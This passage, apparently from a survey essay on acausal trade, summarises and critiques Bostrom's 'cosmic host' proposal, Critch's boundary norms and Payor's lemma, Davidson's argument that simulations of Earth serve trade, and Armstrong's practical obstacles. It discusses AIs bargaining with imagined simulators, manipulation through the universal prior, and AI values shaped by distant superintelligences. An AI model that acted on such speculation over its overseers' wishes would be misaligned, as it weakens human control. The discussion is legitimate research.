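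The critic accepts that this often works, but says it sometimes fails. A model of air without friction is accurate in most places but completely wrong in the thin layer next to an aircraft's wing, and that layer partly determines how the aircraft flies. The universal prior contains agents who reason about the universal prior, and a small change to such a self-referring system can completely change how it behaves. This is a good reason not to assume that a conclusion about the exact prior also applies to a real AI.

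Penalising slow programs may not remove the danger either. Xu reports Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program might work by searching for another program to do the job, and that this search could find a program with goals of its own if it doesn't look for the fastest one.

Opposing influences might also cancel within the prior. If agents in 100 equally simple universes each want a different decision, they could all conclude that trying to influence it is a waste of effort. Xu suggests that each could try with 1% probability, which gives about a 37% chance that exactly one tries. On average, each would get a hundredth of the influence, minus what they lose when several try at once. They might also agree acausally to push for a compromise. But Xu thinks they may often not need to compete, because weight falls so quickly with length that one simple universe could dominate any given decision.

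Humans could avoid the problem by not using the prior for important decisions. If people in other universes reason the same way, nobody will use it, so nobody will have a reason to try to influence it. An AI that wants to bargain would then have no agreed way to weigh its possible simulators.

### The cosmic host

An AI may not need to identify its simulators if most of them want similar things. In his 2024 manuscript, Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the powers whose preferences matter most at the largest scale. The host might include simulators, distant civilisations, superintelligences or a god. He thinks the host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. He argues that an AI should respect whatever norms the host's members share.

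The members might have nothing in common, or even be at war, but Bostrom suggests several ways they could come to agree. Advanced societies may develop along similar lines, particularly once they all have AI advisers and can redesign themselves. Alignment might usually fail in the same direction, so that unaligned AIs from different planets end up with the same goal. Members with different goals could also base their choices on models of each other. Even enemies can favour the same norm, as when two countries at war both wish that someone strong enough would step in and stop them.

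Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons for following such norms. The prudential reason is that the host may be able to help or harm us, or to affect things we care about elsewhere. Morally, he compares humanity to a guest in someone's house, who should follow the house rules even if they seem odd. He doesn't claim to know what the norms are. They might allow each civilisation to spend some of its resources as it likes. They might also determine how much say each civilisation has, and we shouldn't assume that each gets one vote, since votes could instead be allotted per joule of energy.

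Bostrom thinks the host would probably care less about an AI's exact goals than about whether the AI cooperates, which depends partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily it is satisfied. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. An AI with similar preferences would leave more for others, and Bostrom suggests that it might be technically easier to build than one fully aligned with human wishes.

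In earlier work, Bostrom proposed giving an AI "porous" values, which superintelligences elsewhere could easily influence. Like the cosmic host, this doesn't require anyone to identify a particular partner. But superintelligences that care nothing for humans could also influence such an AI easily, so the idea depends on what most superintelligences want.

The host might not want us to solve alignment. If most of its members are unaligned AIs that share one goal, they may prefer that our AI share it. If unaligned AIs usually have competing goals and insatiable appetites, the host may prefer an AI with modest human values. Bostrom also notes that some prudential reasons for obeying depend on not knowing one's situation, so they could disappear as a civilisation learns more. Matolcsi asks his AI to commit early for the same reason.

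According to a 2026 critique on LessWrong, Bostrom's case requires five assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, able to coordinate across enormous distances, and interested in what happens far away. Some of their preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. Each assumption depends on the earlier ones, and if each were 80% likely given those before it, the chance that all five hold would be only about a third.

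The critic doubts in particular that advanced civilisations would want to influence anyone. They might hide from each other for fear of attack, or stay silent so that others develop differently from them. They might wait billions of years, doing almost nothing, until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. The critic also argues that a rule one strong civilisation can impose with almost no effort isn't a norm, because it doesn't depend on others expecting everyone to follow it. The weaker party might still have to obey, but only while the stronger one is watching or might be.

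It is also unclear how an AI would discover the norms. It might work out by pure reasoning what cooperative agents tend to value, but perhaps not whether any exist nearby or what they have agreed on. The critic offers a short list of norms that many reflective, cooperative agents might share, including forming accurate beliefs, preventing extreme suffering, and avoiding irreversible losses. These norms are plausible, but a thoughtful human would have written the same list without considering aliens.

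### Critch's shared norms

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues that civilisations could settle on norms without simulating each other, by writing down arguments about what civilisations in general should do. These arguments could refer to the conclusions of others considering the same question. Producing something that a great many civilisations value, and being rewarded by all of them, is also more efficient than trading with one partner at a time. And a civilisation can help decide what others accept, for example by refusing certain trades.

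Critch uses a result called Payor's lemma to show that such reasoning needn't go round in circles. Let x be the statement that every civilisation keeps a certain norm. Suppose they will keep it if they can prove the conditional "if x is provable, then x is true". The lemma says that they do keep it:

1. If x is true, the conditional is true as well, since its second half is x.
2. Anyone with a proof of x could therefore turn it into a proof of the conditional.
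3. By assumption, if the conditional is provable, every civilisation keeps the norm, so x is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together imply that if x is provable, then x is true.
5. This is the conditional, so the civilisations have now proved it.
6. By step 3, every civilisation keeps the norm.

The proof is shorter than the one for two FairBots because it doesn't need Löb's theorem. Each civilisation acts on a proof that the norm would hold if it were provable, whereas FairBot acts only on a proof that its opponent cooperates.

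The lemma shows how civilisations could settle on a norm without simulating each other, but not which norm they would choose. This is the problem of multiple equilibria again, since the same six steps apply to "leave weaker species alone" and to "take whatever weaker species have", as long as civilisations would adopt either norm on those terms.

Critch's candidate is respect for boundaries, by which he means getting consent before entering someone else's space. Cells, bodies, homes, computer networks and countries all have boundaries. Most people see a rule against entering a home uninvited as more fundamental than a rule about fashion, and he suggests that this may be because the first rule protects a boundary. The same norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations to get it before filling our part of the universe with copies of themselves.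 He also expects civilisations to prefer norms that others can discover in time to follow.

A reviewer of the post agreed that acausal trade would mostly use abstract reasoning and that it helps to think about many partners at once, but disputed much of the rest. The reviewer argued that human moral philosophy reflects life on Earth, and that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we can't guess. The reviewer also objected that Critch hasn't provided much mathematics to support the importance of boundaries, that searching for proofs takes too much computation, and that nobody knows how to extend the proof-based results far beyond simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

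The reviewer also questioned whether the norms would protect humans from an AI that followed them. People usually argue that you should be nice to others so that they will be nice to you, which is less persuasive to an agent with little to fear. Other civilisations might not consider us advanced enough to count, or might think that our treatment of animals has already put us among the defectors. Critch himself doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey such norms, and says that the norms don't solve the problem of AI safety.

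### Would every simulation of Earth serve trade?

Tom Davidson argues in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a short dialogue from 2026, that our world is just what a trader would want to simulate, because it is about to develop the ability to make binding deals. His imaginary sceptic suggests that someone might simulate Earth for entertainment or to study alternative histories. Davidson replies that any such simulation would still reveal who holds power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Its owners could sell this information to traders, who would then need to run fewer simulations of their own.

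Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had a similar idea in 2012. *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?* describes his talk, in which he suggested that superintelligences in separate parts of the multiverse might look for each other by simulating whole histories from the Big Bang. They would spend most of their time on the period just before a superintelligence appears, which might explain why we find ourselves in that period.

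A commenter objected that Davidson's title was too confident, because every known decision theory has serious flaws and so none lets us derive acausal trade with much confidence. Even if such trade is possible, our simulators may not follow a theory that recommends it, or we may have nothing they want.

Davidson answered that you don't need to solve ethics to know that murder is wrong. He thinks CDT allows trade through simulations and that, at first glance, EDT and updateless decision theory support acausal trade, so it's enough for some powerful agents to follow one of these theories. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that the theories we have may be a poor sample of the possible ones, since people studied decision theory for half a century before anyone thought of updateless theories. The commenter added that people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas.

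Davidson's analogy with murder is weak, because almost everyone agrees about murder and very few people have an opinion about acausal trade. But he needs only some such trade to happen somewhere, a much weaker claim than the one in his title. Other commenters pointed out a problem with his claim about the market for information, which is that people often produce information useful to others and never sell it. Another problem is that someone who reran events ten times and kept the most entertaining version would have a distorted record, which would be worth less to traders.

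The commenter's more specific objection was that civilisations could free-ride. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each can simulate only a sample and decide how much to give based on how civilisations usually behave. A civilisation could then receive gifts without giving any. If enough did this, the trade would collapse.

Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, then each is simulated a million times on average, however many civilisations there are. Simulators could reward only the civilisations that they see being generous to those they simulate in turn. Suppose that each gift takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the recipient. A generous civilisation that gives a million gifts and receives a million gains a net 2 million units. A free-rider gains 3 million if the gifts it receives depend only on average behaviour, but nothing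 if they depend on its own.

This answers the objection about sampling, but checking takes a lot of computation. Whether a simulated civilisation is generous depends on how it treats the million it simulates, which depends in turn on how they treat the million that each of them simulates. At the second level there are 10¹² simulations. Oesterheld's method of sometimes cooperating without running a simulation would keep the total finite only if each civilisation skipped the check more than 99.9999% of the time, and free-riders would then almost always be treated generously. Checking just one simulated civilisation, chosen at random, would take much less computation but would be no more conclusive than it is in a game with three players. Civilisations would probably have to replace most of the simulations with general reasoning about each other, as Critch suggests.

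Davidson also proposed that when a civilisation you simulate starts running its own simulations, you could make sure that one of them contains your universe. The civilisation would then have to decide how to treat you, and you could reward it based on that decision. Its counterpart in base reality can't rule out being in this position, so it has a reason to treat the civilisations it simulates well. Davidson presented this as a possible equilibrium and acknowledged that civilisations might not reach it.

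### Armstrong's practical obstacles

Stuart Armstrong concluded in his series of posts on acausal trade that most of the obstacles are practical, though he had expected to find subtle theoretical problems. Only two large theoretical questions remained. One is how to deal with infinitely many agents. The other is whether agents should honour a deal that they would have made, before any of them existed, with every agent that might have existed. Under this deal, they would all maximise a single combined set of values, but some would have to honour it even though they gain nothing by the time they accept it.

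One practical problem is what Armstrong calls a double decrease. When fewer agents take part in a trading network, each remaining agent gets less out of it and so contributes less. If each agent's contribution is proportional to the number of members, a network that shrinks from 100 members to 50 loses three quarters of its total contributions. The same effect helps a growing network.

Networks could be small for many reasons. Agents may be so unusual that nobody can guess they exist. They may want incompatible things, follow different decision theories, or disagree about how to divide the gains. Their makers may have built them never to trade acausally, perhaps to protect them from extortion.

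But Armstrong says there could be so many possible agents that plenty of trade happens anyway. He thinks the number would probably have to be that large to make up for how much each agent has to guess about partners it can only imagine.
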